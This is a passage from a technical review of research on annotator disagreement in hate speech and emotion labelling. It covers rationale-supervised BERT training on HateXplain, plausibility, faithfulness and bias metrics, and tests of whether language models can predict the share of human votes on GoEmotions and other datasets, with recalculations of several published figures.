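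tᵢ = exp(mᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ/τ)

The temperature, τ, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highlighted words:

| | That | referee | is | a | useless | clown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who marked it | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Target at τ = 1 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Target at τ = 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

At a temperature of 1, the three words that nobody marked still get a third of the weight. The team therefore tuned the temperature on the validation posts. Normal posts have no highlights, so every word gets the same weight, or about 0.17 in a six-word post.

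These weights serve as a target for BERT's attention. BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, and each head calculates how much every word should draw on every other word. BERT also places a marker before the text and classifies the post from what this marker has gathered. The team compared the marker's attention weights in the last layer, aᵢ, with the target:

L = L(class) − λ Σᵢ tᵢ log aᵢ

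L(class) is the usual loss for predicting the label, and λ sets how much weight the highlights get. HateXplain reports the best performance at λ = 100.

*Why Is It Hate Speech?* (Kim, Lee and Sohn, 2022) points out a flaw in this target. If everyone highlights all six words about the referee, each word gets a weight of 0.17, the same as in a normal post. This is most likely when a post expresses hatred without slurs, because people then tend to highlight most of the sentence. The target is therefore least informative for these posts, where a classifier most needs guidance.

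### How far the highlights agree

Mathew and colleagues measured agreement by calculating the Jaccard overlap between each pair of people's highlights on the same post. The average was 0.54. For comparison, they simulated three people each highlighting five random words per post, which gave an average overlap of 0.36.

The figure for random highlights looks much too high. If two people each pick five of 23 words at random, the expected overlap is

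Σₖ P(k) · k/(10 − k) = 0.13

where P(k) is the probability that they have k words in common. An overlap of 0.36 would be about right for posts of ten words. Short posts do raise the average, since two people who pick five words from a five-word post always match. But if the other posts were all equally long, nearly 30% of posts would need to have only five words to bring the average up to 0.36.

Alternatively, the team's code may have also counted agreement on the words that neither person highlighted. Averaging the overlap for highlighted words with the overlap for unhighlighted words gives 0.39 for random picks from a 23-word post and 0.36 for a 15-word post. The published 0.54 would then correspond to an overlap of only about 0.35 on the highlighted words. Muscato and colleagues do report an overlap of 0.35 "across annotators".

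However, their 0.35 may instead be the share of highlighted words that all the annotators marked. In the post about illegal immigration that they reproduce, the average overlap between pairs of annotators is 0.61, but all three marked only four of the nine highlighted words (0.44). Muhumuza and colleagues, who compared only highlighted words, found averages of 0.57 to 0.59 on posts split between hateful and offensive. This suggests that the 0.54 is right and only the random baseline is wrong. Recalculating both from the released highlights would settle the question. In either case, people agreed further above chance than the original comparison suggests, though random picks are an easy standard to beat because they can include words like "the", which people don't highlight as reasons for calling a post hateful.

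Muscato and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the highlights. For a typical post, an overlap of 0.54 would mean an alpha of about 0.61, and an overlap of 0.35 would mean about 0.37. The reported alpha is about midway between these, so it can't show which overlap is right. On posts with a hateful or offensive majority, alpha for the class labels is only about 0.30, so annotators seem to have agreed more on the important words than on the class. This may be partly because they were all justifying the same final label.

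Agreement is higher in some other datasets. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that give reasons, reports average kappas of 0.62 to 0.85 for six datasets on tasks such as checking claims and judging film reviews. In most of those datasets, people marked whole sentences, which makes agreement on individual words easier. For *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate speech dataset, extra guidance sessions raised agreement when annotators highlighted the posts again. But the sessions may also have removed defensible differences, the same objection that Aroyo and Welty raise to detailed guidelines.

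### Plausibility and faithfulness

A classifier's rationale is the words it appears to give the most weight. DeYoung and colleagues call a rationale plausible if it matches what people would highlight, and faithful if it contains the words the model actually relied on. A classifier that relied on slang to recognize posts from Gab could still appear to give the most weight to an insult, and its rationale would then be plausible but not faithful.

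Three scores measure plausibility:

- **Token F1** treats each word as a yes-or-no prediction. If people marked "useless clown" and the model picked "a useless clown", precision is 0.67, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.80.
- **IoU-F1** counts a match only if the overlap is more than half. In this example it is two words out of three, so the rationale counts as a full match.
- **AUPRC**, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures how well the model's weights rank highlighted words above the rest, without a fixed cut-off.

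Two scores measure faithfulness by changing the text:

comprehensiveness = p(whole post) − p(post without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(whole post) − p(rationale alone)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the class it originally predicted. Suppose the model gives the referee sentence a probability of 0.80 for offensive, 0.30 when "useless clown" is removed, and 0.75 when it sees only those two words. Comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. For HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues used the model's five highest-weighted words, to match the average length of a human rationale.

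HateXplain took the weights either from attention or from LIME, a method that repeatedly changes the text and fits a simple model to see which words affect the prediction. LIME takes longer but doesn't assume that attention explains the decision. DeYoung and colleagues warn that attention weights often don't explain it, and cite research showing that a model can learn to make them misleading.

### Measuring bias against groups

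Mathew and colleagues also hoped that rationales would make classifiers less likely to flag a post merely because it mentions, say, Muslims. They combined hateful and offensive posts into one "toxic" class and calculated three scores for each of ten groups. Each score is the probability that the model gives a random toxic post a higher toxicity score than a random normal post, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

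- The within-group score (subgroup AUC) uses toxic and normal posts about the group.
- The false-alarm score (BPSN AUC) compares normal posts about the group with toxic posts about other things. It is low if the model tends to regard mentions of the group as toxic.
- The missed-abuse score (BNSP AUC) compares toxic posts about the group with normal posts about other things. It is low if the model overlooks abuse of the group.

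To combine the ten groups, they used a power mean that gives extra weight to the worst results:

M = ( (1/10) Σ m⁻⁵ )^(−1/5)

If nine groups score 0.85 and one scores 0.60, the combined score is 0.79, compared with an ordinary average of 0.83. The combined score can still hide a low score for one group. The best model's combined within-group score was about 0.81, but its score for posts about Asians was about 0.7.

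### What training on rationales achieved in 2020

Training on rationales worked roughly as intended with an older network that reads a post word by word in both directions. Token F1 rose from 0.369 to 0.506 and AUPRC from 0.643 to 0.841. The within-group score rose from 0.653 to 0.691, but the false-alarm score worsened from 0.662 to 0.636, so the paper's statement that rationales improved all the bias scores isn't quite right.

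BERT's results were stranger. Its bias scores improved, but after training to match people's highlights, its attention matched them less well than before. Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu (2022), in *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT*, trained the same kind of model again with different values of λ, and their results suggest an explanation:

| | BERT without rationales (2020) | BERT with rationales (2020) | Mehra and colleagues, λ = 0.001 | Mehra and colleagues, λ = 100 |
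|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.497 | 0.411 | 0.445 | 0.567 |
| AUPRC | 0.778 | 0.626 | 0.685 | 0.868 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.447 | 0.424 | 0.415 | 0.585 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | 0.160 | 0.122 | 0.070 |
| Within-group score | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.814 | 0.761 |
| False-alarm score | 0.709 | 0.745 | 0.764 | 0.713 |
| Missed-abuse score | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.792 |

On all seven measures, the 2020 model with rationales is closer to the new model with λ = 0.001 than to the one with λ = 100, the value that Mathew and colleagues say worked best. They may have reported explanation and bias scores from a model that the highlights barely influenced. They also say that plausibility improved as they increased λ, which fits the new results better than it fits their own table. But a mix-up is only a possibility, because the 2020 model's accuracy of 0.698 is closer to the λ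 = 100 model's 0.689 than to the λ = 0.001 model's 0.669.

The new results also cast doubt on the improvement in bias. At λ = 100, the within-group and false-alarm scores are almost the same as those of BERT without rationales. They are higher at λ = 0.001, but a weight that small could hardly have affected what the model learned, so the difference may only be random variation between training runs. When Eilertsen and colleagues later raised the weight on rationales from 0 to 100 in a different method, the within-group score stayed between 0.711 and 0.722.

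Mehra and colleagues also varied how they combined the annotators' highlights. Keeping only words that every annotator marked gave an accuracy of 0.700, against 0.689 for averaging and 0.680 for keeping words that any annotator marked. The 1.1-point gain over averaging amounts to about 21 test posts, too few to rule out chance. Averaging gave the best token F1 (0.567, against 0.535 and 0.556) and the best AUPRC. They nevertheless credit the other two methods with large gains in plausibility, because they compare them with the published 2020 scores rather than with their own model trained on averaged highlights.

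### Predicting hidden highlights

In a method called masked rationale prediction, Kim and colleagues train BERT on the highlights before training it to classify posts. They give each word in a post a yes if more than half of the annotators highlighted it, and a no otherwise. They then train BERT to predict half of these answers from the post and the other half. For the referee sentence, BERT might be given the yes for "clown" and have to predict the yes for "useless". Afterwards, they train the same model to predict the class from the text alone.

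This avoids the uniform-target problem, because every word is marked yes in a fully highlighted post and no in a normal post. But nothing in the last stage of training keeps BERT's attention on the highlighted words.

Eilertsen and colleagues train on the classes and highlights together, in a method called supervised rational attention. They choose one attention head, the seventh in layer eight, and add a penalty for abusive posts:

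L = L(class) + α · (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

Here n is the number of words, aᵢ is the head's attention to word i, and rᵢ is 1 if at least half of the people highlighted the word and 0 otherwise. α is a weight, set to 10, not Krippendorff's alpha. The attention weights add up to 1, so with five highlighted words the penalty cannot reach zero. It is lowest when the head divides its attention equally among those five.

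The two methods treat some disagreements differently. If only two people highlighted words in a post and only one of them marked a particular word, masked rationale prediction drops that word, while supervised rational attention keeps it.

| | BERT | BERT with extra training on the posts, no rationales | Masked rationale prediction | Supervised rational attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.700 | 0.704 | 0.696 |
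| IoU-F1 | 0.130 | 0.135 | 0.141 | 0.539 |
| Token F1 | 0.497 | 0.435 | 0.504 | 0.651 |
| AUPRC | 0.778 | 0.608 | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.447 | 0.401 | 0.479 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.067 | −0.013 |
| Within-group score | 0.762 | 0.790 | 0.815 | 0.714 |
| False-alarm score | 0.709 | 0.677 | 0.748 | 0.718 |
| Missed-abuse score | 0.757 | 0.809 | 0.854 | 0.835 |

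Masked rationale prediction has the best bias scores. Extra training without rationales, in which BERT guessed hidden words in the posts, accounts for about half of the improvement in two of them. The rest may come from the rationales. The best evidence for this is the false-alarm score, which extra training without rationales made worse. The method did little for plausibility, since token F1 barely rose and AUPRC fell.

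Eilertsen and colleagues describe their IoU-F1 of 0.539 as 2.4 times the best earlier score, 0.222. That comparison is doubtful because their model with α set to 0 is an ordinary BERT and should score much like the 2020 BERT, but its IoU-F1 was 0.019 instead of 0.130 and its token F1 was 0.122 instead of 0.497. They looked at a different attention head and probably scored the rationales differently. Within their own experiment, IoU-F1 still improved greatly, from 0.019 to about 0.54, and the scores varied little over five training runs.

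The model may not rely on the words its attention picks out. The penalty applies to only one of BERT's 144 attention heads, so the model could satisfy it by focusing that head on the highlighted words while classifying posts with the other 143. The scores are compatible with this, since accuracy hardly changed as the researchers increased α, and comprehensiveness was lower than for BERT without rationales. The better sufficiency score shows that the chosen words are enough to support the prediction, but an obvious slur would be enough for almost any classifier.

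### Keeping the disagreement in the highlights

Both methods reduce the highlights to one answer per word, which discards disagreement just as a majority label does. Muscato and colleagues trained both with other versions of the highlights. For the referee sentence, these would be:

- **Hard:** "useless" and "clown", the words that most people marked.
- **Union:** "referee", "useless" and "clown", the words that anyone marked.
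- **Random:** a random sample of words.
- **Full:** all six words.
- **Soft:** the share of people who marked each word, so 0.33 for "referee", 0.67 for "useless" and 1 for "clown".

They combined the soft highlights with soft class labels and all other highlights with majority labels. They also tried several losses for the soft versions, including soft cross-entropy and KL divergence. For HateXplain, they found it best to average the attention from all the words in a post instead of using only the marker's.

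To go with the soft labels, they added soft measures. Besides soft accuracy and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, these include soft comprehensiveness, which weakens each word in proportion to the model's attention instead of deleting the top few. They count AUPRC as soft too, because it needs no cut-off for the model's weights. The table shows some of the 12 measures of accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness for eight of the ten models they report:

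| Method and highlights | Accuracy | IoU-F1 | Token F1 | Compre­hensiveness | Soft accuracy | Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is better) | AUPRC | Soft compre­hensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked prediction, hard | 0.704 | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.479 | 0.688 | 0.125 | 0.745 | 0.652 |
| Masked prediction, union | 0.703 | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.421 | 0.668 | 0.134 | 0.239 | 0.578 |
| Masked prediction, soft (KL) | 0.704 | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.370 | 0.655 | 0.139 | 0.435 | 0.513 |
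| Supervised attention, hard | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.417 | 0.644 | 0.180 | 0.753 | 0.442 |
| Supervised attention, union | 0.674 | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.428 | 0.692 | 0.124 | 0.764 | 0.509 |
| Supervised attention, random | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.380 | 0.676 | 0.131 | 0.681 | 0.510 |
| Supervised attention, soft (cross-entropy) | 0.687 | 0.372 | 0.474 | 0.332 | 0.702 | 0.118 | 0.725 | 0.417 |
| Supervised attention, soft (KL) | 0.684 | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.406 | 0.694 | 0.120 | 0.798 | 0.386 |

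### Do softer versions really do better?

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer versions, in which they include union and random, do better on both hard and soft measures. This is true if we count only which model scores best on each measure. Softer versions lead on eight of the 12 measures and hard ones on three, with a tie on accuracy. But seven of the ten models are softer versions and only two are hard, so the softer ones had many more chances to come first.

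Comparing the hard and soft versions of the same method gives a different result. For masked rationale prediction, the hard version beats the soft version trained with the KL divergence on nine measures, loses on two and ties on one. It even does better on all six soft measures. For supervised rational attention, the hard version and the soft KL version win six measures each. The soft version trained with cross-entropy predicts the vote shares best but loses to the hard version on nine measures. On a Portuguese dataset, hard supervised attention scores best on all three plausibility measures.

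The clearest success for soft training is the drop in supervised attention's Jensen–Shannon divergence. Soft labels may contribute little even to this, because the union version does almost as well with majority labels. Soft accuracy is harder to interpret. The paper's appendix defines it as Σₖ pₖqₖ, where p is the vote shares and q the model's probabilities, and not as the overlap that Kurniawan and colleagues use. For a post with vote shares of 0.67 and 0.33, a model that predicts those shares would score 0.56, while one that is certain of the majority label would score 0.67. If the researchers used this formula, soft training did well even though the measure favours certainty over matching the vote shares.

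The gains in plausibility are the least reliable. For both hard models, accuracy, macro-F1 and all the plausibility and ordinary faithfulness scores match those in the original papers to three decimals, so Muscato and colleagues seem to have copied them. The softer models' scores come from new code. For masked prediction, IoU-F1 rises from 0.141 to 0.498 with soft highlights while AUPRC falls from 0.745 to 0.435, which is hard to explain if the model's attention simply became more like that of humans. A change in how the code calculates IoU-F1 would explain the rise. The appendix doesn't show whether this happened, since its formula for IoU-F1 is algebraically the same as token F1, yet the two have different values in the table.

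The model trained on random words had the highest IoU-F1, 0.557. The paper doesn't specify whether these words came from the whole post or only from the words that people had highlighted, which would be a reasonable way to keep some variation. If they came from the whole post, a model that learned to attend to arbitrary words matched people better than one that learned from their highlights, and IoU-F1 is unlikely to be a good measure of plausibility.

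Muscato and colleagues trained with one fixed random seed, so small differences may be due to chance. Accuracy in Eilertsen and colleagues' experiments had a standard deviation of 0.007 over five seeds, about as large as most of the gaps between hard and soft versions. Muscato and colleagues' significance tests don't show whether soft training beats hard training, because they compare the hard and soft versions of each measure, such as accuracy and soft accuracy, across about ten models.

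The paper also uses the post about illegal immigration to argue that soft training captures more varied reasons. The hard model picked out the same six words as one of the annotators, while the soft model picked out all nine words that anyone had marked. Those nine words cover every annotator's reasons but don't show which words the annotators agreed on. The soft model also gave the label "offensive" a probability of 0.7, although two of the three annotators had called the post hateful.

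Finally, five people of different ages, genders and nationalities rated the soft model's explanations for 40 posts. They often disagreed. For a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, their ratings of plausibility ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5. They saw no explanations from the hard model, so their ratings can't show which model's explanations people prefer. Showing people both explanations for the same post, without saying which model produced which, would test this.

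## Whether language models can predict the disagreement

Soft labels and per-annotator heads both require human votes, which are expensive to collect. A large language model has been trained on a vast amount of writing by people who disagree, so it might be able to predict how annotators would split without being trained on any votes. If it could predict the vote shares, and not only the majority label, a platform could use it to find contentious posts before anyone had labelled them.

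### Percentages or repeated answers

Researchers can ask a model what percentage of annotators would choose each label, or they can ask it for a label many times and count the answers. The answers can differ because language models generate text partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature. If seven out of ten answers are "hateful", the predicted share is 70%.

Counting a model's answers measures how consistent the model is, which may have little to do with how many people would agree with its answer. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 60% of annotators would call a post hateful. If researchers ask it for the most common label, it should answer "hateful" every time, and the count will show 100% for that label.

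Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared the two methods. They turned GoEmotions into three yes-or-no tasks: whether a comment expresses a positive, a negative or an ambiguous emotion. They also used the Gab Hate Corpus and a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. They combined four choices into 60 set-ups:

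- five model sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters
- an ordinary chat model answering directly, a chat model prompted to reason step by step, or a "reasoning" model that writes out long deliberations before answering
- five labelled examples in the prompt, or none
- a percentage, or ten sampled answers

They scored the predictions in two ways. If pᵢ is the share of annotators who said yes to item i and p̂ᵢ is the model's prediction, then

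variance correlation = Corr( pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) )

distributional alignment = (1/N) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

Variance correlation is high if the model predicts the most even splits where people were most divided. It ignores the direction of the split, so a model that predicts 80% yes where only 20% of people said yes scores as well as one that predicts 20%. Distributional alignment, which is better when lower despite its name, gives the 80% prediction an error of 0.60.

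Asking for percentages gave a better variance correlation than sampling in 95% of 120 paired comparisons, and better alignment in 92.5%. Sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label. The prompts largely explain both results, because the sampling prompt asked how the majority of annotators would label the item. When annotators split three to two, a model that gives the correct majority label every time has an alignment error of 0.40. The experiment is a good reason not to measure disagreement by sampling majority labels, but it does not show how well sampling would work if the prompt asked the model to answer as one randomly chosen annotator.

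### Language models against small trained models

Ni and colleagues also trained two small encoders, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, to predict the vote shares from 2,000 labelled items per dataset (1,250 for the chatbot preferences). The table compares DeBERTa with the best score that any language model reached when asked for percentages:

| Task | Variance correlation, best language model | Variance correlation, DeBERTa | Alignment error, best language model | Alignment error, DeBERTa |
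|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 0.274 | 0.336 | 0.201 | 0.178 |
| Negative emotion | 0.444 | 0.530 | 0.198 | 0.168 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.183 | 0.289 | 0.230 | 0.186 |
| Hate speech on Gab | 0.461 | 0.554 | 0.135 | 0.115 |

DeBERTa did better than the language models everywhere except on the chatbot preferences, even though the language models' figures are the best of 30 set-ups, chosen after the results were known. On the chatbot preferences, DeBERTa's variance correlation was close to zero.

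Larger language models usually did better, but size helped them predict majority labels more than it helped them predict disagreement. For negative emotions, a 32-billion-parameter model had a variance correlation of 0.444, while DeepSeek-V3, a chat model with 671 billion parameters, had 0.208 with the same kind of prompt. Including examples in the prompt improved predictions for the Gab posts and worsened them for the ambiguous emotions.

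The GoEmotions scores come from unusually contentious comments. Ni and colleagues used only items with at least four votes, to limit the effect of careless votes. GoEmotions collected extra votes only where the first three annotators had no label in common, so this rule left 20,014 comments, about a third of the dataset. Ni and colleagues describe their sample as keeping the original distribution, but they drew it from that third.

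The paper doesn't report how closely a second group of people would match the first, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would find a positive emotion in a comment. A model that predicted exactly 60% would still differ from the share among five random annotators by 0.17 on average, and the share among a second panel of five would differ by 0.24. If the true share is 80%, these errors are 0.13 and 0.19. The best language models' errors on GoEmotions, 0.20 to 0.23, are therefore not obviously worse than those of five more people. On comments with a clearer answer, the second panel's error would be smaller.

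### Does training on checkable answers do harm?

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and reward them for right answers. Ni and colleagues tested these models on 200 strongly split items per task, where at least two annotators had dissented and the minority was at least a third of the votes. The reasoning models matched the votes better than chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem, because step-by-step prompting improved ordinary chat models in 70% of comparisons. The researchers suspect that training on single right answers makes a model worse at identifying several defensible ones.

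They also read 40 Gab posts on which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3 had differed most. R1's responses usually treated all annotators as applying the guidelines in the same way, whereas V3's discussed how people of different backgrounds might react. V3 predicted a more even split for 87.5% of the posts.

A model that tends to predict even splits has a great advantage on items chosen for being evenly split. Predicting 50% every time, without reading the items, would give an error of at most 0.10 on a three-to-two split. Every system in the study had a larger error than that on the strongly split GoEmotions comments, where the best language models had errors between 0.156 and 0.178 and the best encoder between 0.138 and 0.153. On the ordinary test items, the reasoning models had the lower alignment error in 62% of comparisons. The result on split items may therefore show mostly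 that chat models make predictions closer to 50%.

The choice of models raises another doubt, because only R1, the largest reasoning model, had itself gone through this kind of reinforcement learning. The four smaller ones were Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's written reasoning. R1 and V3 are the fairest pair to compare because they were trained from the same base model. On the strongly split items, R1 matched the votes better than V3 in 13 of 20 comparisons, so the poor result for reasoning models comes from the four smaller models.

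A cleaner experiment nevertheless supports the researchers' suspicion. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested two eight-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, they asked each model to label a GoEmotions comment positive or negative and give a confidence between 0.5 and 1, then converted that confidence into a predicted vote share. Their error measure is the same as Ni and colleagues' alignment error.

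| Training | Qwen3 accuracy | Qwen3 error | Llama 3.1 accuracy | Llama 3.1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.769 | 0.235 | 0.757 | 0.221 |
| Majority labels | 0.826 | 0.246 | 0.836 | 0.188 |
| Majority labels, then rewards for correct labels | 0.832 | 0.247 | 0.846 | 0.211 |
| Labels, reasons and confidence | 0.824 | 0.156 | 0.817 | 0.136 |
| Labels, reasons and confidence, then rewards for correct labels | 0.831 | 0.162 | 0.834 | 0.153 |
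| Full method, with rewards for matching the vote shares | 0.838 | 0.147 | 0.852 | 0.130 |

In all four before-and-after comparisons, rewarding correct labels raised accuracy but worsened the match with the annotators' votes, though for Qwen3 the changes were small. On the other two tasks, sarcasm and offensive language, the match improved in some cases and worsened in others. The untrained models already matched the votes poorly. On average, 75% of a comment's annotators in this set chose the same label, so always answering 50% would give an error of 0.25, barely worse than the untrained models' error.

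Reinforcement learning can also improve the match if the reward depends on the vote shares. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 4,600 GoEmotions comments sorted into Ekman's six emotions and Neutral. They report a Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) of 0.681 before training, 0.542 after training that rewarded giving the majority label a high probability, and 0.449 after training that rewarded closeness to the vote shares. The corresponding divergences are roughly 0.46, 0.29 and 0.20.

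Wu and colleagues also tried to make the model learn more from divided comments by multiplying the reward by how evenly the votes were split. This probably does less than they intended, because their training algorithm compares several answers to the same comment and rescales the rewards within that group, so multiplying them all by the same number has almost no effect. Unanimous comments are the exception, because their rewards all become zero and the model learns nothing from them. With the multiplier, the distance was slightly worse (0.465), but macro-F1 rose from 0.544 to 0.589. Both figures come from single runs.

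### All 28 labels at once

Inoshita and colleagues kept all the GoEmotions labels. They gave 2,000 comments to four models with no training on the task, sampled ten answers per comment from each model at each of four temperatures, and compared those 40 answers with the human votes. As a baseline, they used a RoBERTa classifier that others had already trained on GoEmotions. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, overall and by level of annotator agreement. The last column gives the entropy correlation, which measures whether a model is more uncertain about comments on which people disagree more.

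| Model | All comments | All annotators agreed | Some agreed | No two agreed | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.448 | 0.566 | 0.654 | 0.228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.537 | 0.584 | 0.644 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.561 | 0.573 | 0.630 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.314 | 0.466 | 0.567 | 0.235 |
| RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions | 0.299 | 0.10 | – | – | 0.471 |

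Comments without any agreement make up 25% of the sample but only 6.3% of the dataset. Weighting the three groups by their true shares barely changes the averages, to 0.555 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.452 for Qwen3-8B, because unanimous comments are over-represented too. The entropy correlations are probably somewhat too high, however, since having more extreme cases in a sample tends to raise a correlation.

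The instructions are a bigger problem, because the models were asked which emotions the text expressed and were never told that people might disagree. They were also told to choose neutral if the text expressed no specific emotion, while the human annotators were supposed to choose Neutral whenever they were unsure. That may be one reason why three of the four models chose neutral too rarely. The same three chose disapproval much too often, by 16 to 27 percentage points. Qwen3-8B chose neutral too often, and Inoshita and colleagues think its divergence was lowest because this caution helped it avoid large errors.

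Sampling 40 answers added only limited information. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so its entropy depends almost entirely on how many emotions it lists. GPT-5.4-mini had an entropy correlation of 0.216 at this setting and 0.209 at the highest temperature. It seems to have captured what little it did of human disagreement by listing several emotions for comments that divided people, not by changing its answer. The two open models, Llama and Qwen, did gain from sampling. Qwen's correlation rose from 0.114 at zero to about 0.21 at every higher temperature.

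RoBERTa's lead may be overstated, because it may have trained on some of the comments it was tested on. Its training set contains about three-quarters of all GoEmotions comments, and Inoshita and colleagues don't say that they kept their 2,000 test comments out of it. RoBERTa can't have trained on the comments where no two annotators agreed, because the smaller version of the data leaves them out. Comparing scores on those comments alone would be fairer, but the paper doesn't report RoBERTa's.

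### Which emotions the models get right

For each emotion, Inoshita and colleagues correlated how often a model chose it for a comment with the share of human votes it received. The correlations were highest for gratitude (0.63 to 0.76), followed by love (0.51 to 0.66) and admiration (0.40 to 0.53), and lowest for nervousness (0.06 to 0.13), realization (0.06 to 0.18) and approval (0.10 to 0.15). The researchers attribute this to models recognizing emotions that writers name openly and missing those that a reader has to infer from context.

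Human annotators also have trouble with the emotions that the models predict poorly. Across the 27 emotions, the four models' average correlation with the votes correlates at about 0.93 with the kappa between human annotators, compared with 0.51 for the researchers' own measure of how openly comments name an emotion. Annotators barely agree on nervousness, for example, so their vote shares for it are mostly noise, which no model can predict. Low scores on such emotions are therefore weak evidence of a failure peculiar to language models.

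The interrater correlation in the original GoEmotions paper measures how well each annotator matches the others. Its mean over the 27 emotions is 0.28, compared with 0.27 to 0.32 for the four models. A small language model seems to match the annotators about as well as another annotator would. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because 40 answers give a steadier estimate than one person's vote and the sample had extra unanimous comments.

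With 28 labels and only three to five annotators per comment, the divergence can also exceed 0.5 between two human panels that see similar emotions. If one panel chooses anger, annoyance and disappointment for a comment, and another chooses annoyance twice and disapproval once, the divergence between them is 0.54, although all six people saw some degree of displeasure. The paper's title says that language models capture "Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty", but supporting this would have required measuring how far a second human panel differs from the first. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) comes closer to this by comparing the errors of a panel of language models with a known distribution of human labels. GoEmotions has too few votes per comment to supply such a distribution.

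### Correcting the models' habits

Inoshita and colleagues tried three ways to correct the models' answers afterwards. The most effective, isotonic regression, fits a curve for each emotion that converts the model's rate into a human rate and never slopes downwards. If a model chooses disapproval in 60% of its answers where only 25% of people do, the curve lowers the model's rate to 25%. Isotonic regression reduced the divergence by 12% for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 14% for Llama, but made Qwen slightly worse. The lowest divergence any model reached after correction was 0.449, still well above RoBERTa's 0.299.

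The correction also requires a lot of annotation, since each curve was fitted on 1,600 comments with human votes. Ni and colleagues needed only 2,000 to train an encoder that beat every language model they tested on GoEmotions, so anyone with that many annotated comments should probably train a small model instead.

### Stronger models and hate speech

These tests used small or fairly old models. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested newer ones, though not on GoEmotions or HateXplain. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category and compared the answers with human votes on two datasets. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence for the probabilities and for the single most likely label:

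| Model | Hate speech comments, probabilities | Hate speech comments, single label | News sentences, probabilities | News sentences, single label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.268 | 0.293 | 0.157 | 0.294 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.178 | 0.232 | 0.130 | 0.259 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.280 | 0.332 | 0.162 | 0.303 |

The probabilities were closer than the single labels to the annotators' votes every time. Some improvement was likely, since a single label can never match a split vote. But the probabilities were also somewhat related to how much the annotators agreed. Among news sentences that a model had labelled as factual or as the writer's opinion, more annotators generally agreed with the label when the model had given it a higher probability. The prompt asked for the models' own probabilities, not for the share of annotators who chose each label, and Wang and Li had switched off extra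 reasoning. These models might do better with a more direct question or with reasoning switched on.

Imperfect probabilities can still be useful alongside some human labels. Wang and Li, for example, estimated how the rate of hate speech differed between platforms. Without human labels, probabilities gave more accurate estimates than single labels in only five of nine cases. When Wang and Li corrected the models' errors with a small human-labelled sample, probabilities did better in all nine, with errors 3% to 21% lower under the simpler of two correction methods.

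Other work finds that models are often less certain where people disagree, but not always. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), most of the models tested changed their answers between prompts more often on texts that had divided human coders, but one, Mistral, did the opposite. In *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), Lai, Urbinati and colleagues found that uncertainty rose with human disagreement in four models on four content-moderation datasets. But when models chose a label that no annotator had chosen, those with seven or eight billion parameters were more confident than those with one or two billion. A platform that sent moderators only the posts a model was uncertain about would miss many of these mistakes.

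Nobody seems to have published a test of a large language model against HateXplain's individual votes. Muhumuza and colleagues used only BERT, and the GPT-6 Sol result that Paschalides and colleagues report is for single labels. The test would be simple to run. A researcher would give the model the class definitions, ask what percentage of annotators would call each post hateful, offensive or normal, and compute the divergence between its estimates and the votes.

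Predicting the dataset's average shares for every post (about 40% normal and 30% for each of the other classes) would give a divergence of roughly 0.33. The BERT models that Muscato and colleagues trained on HateXplain scored between 0.118 and 0.180. A model can't be expected to reach zero, because each post has only three votes. If 70% of all annotators would call a post hateful and 30% offensive, a model that predicted exactly those shares would still average about 0.09. A language model would therefore have to score close to 0.1 to beat BERT, and a score near 0.3 would be little better than predicting the average shares for every post.

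## The same tasks in other languages

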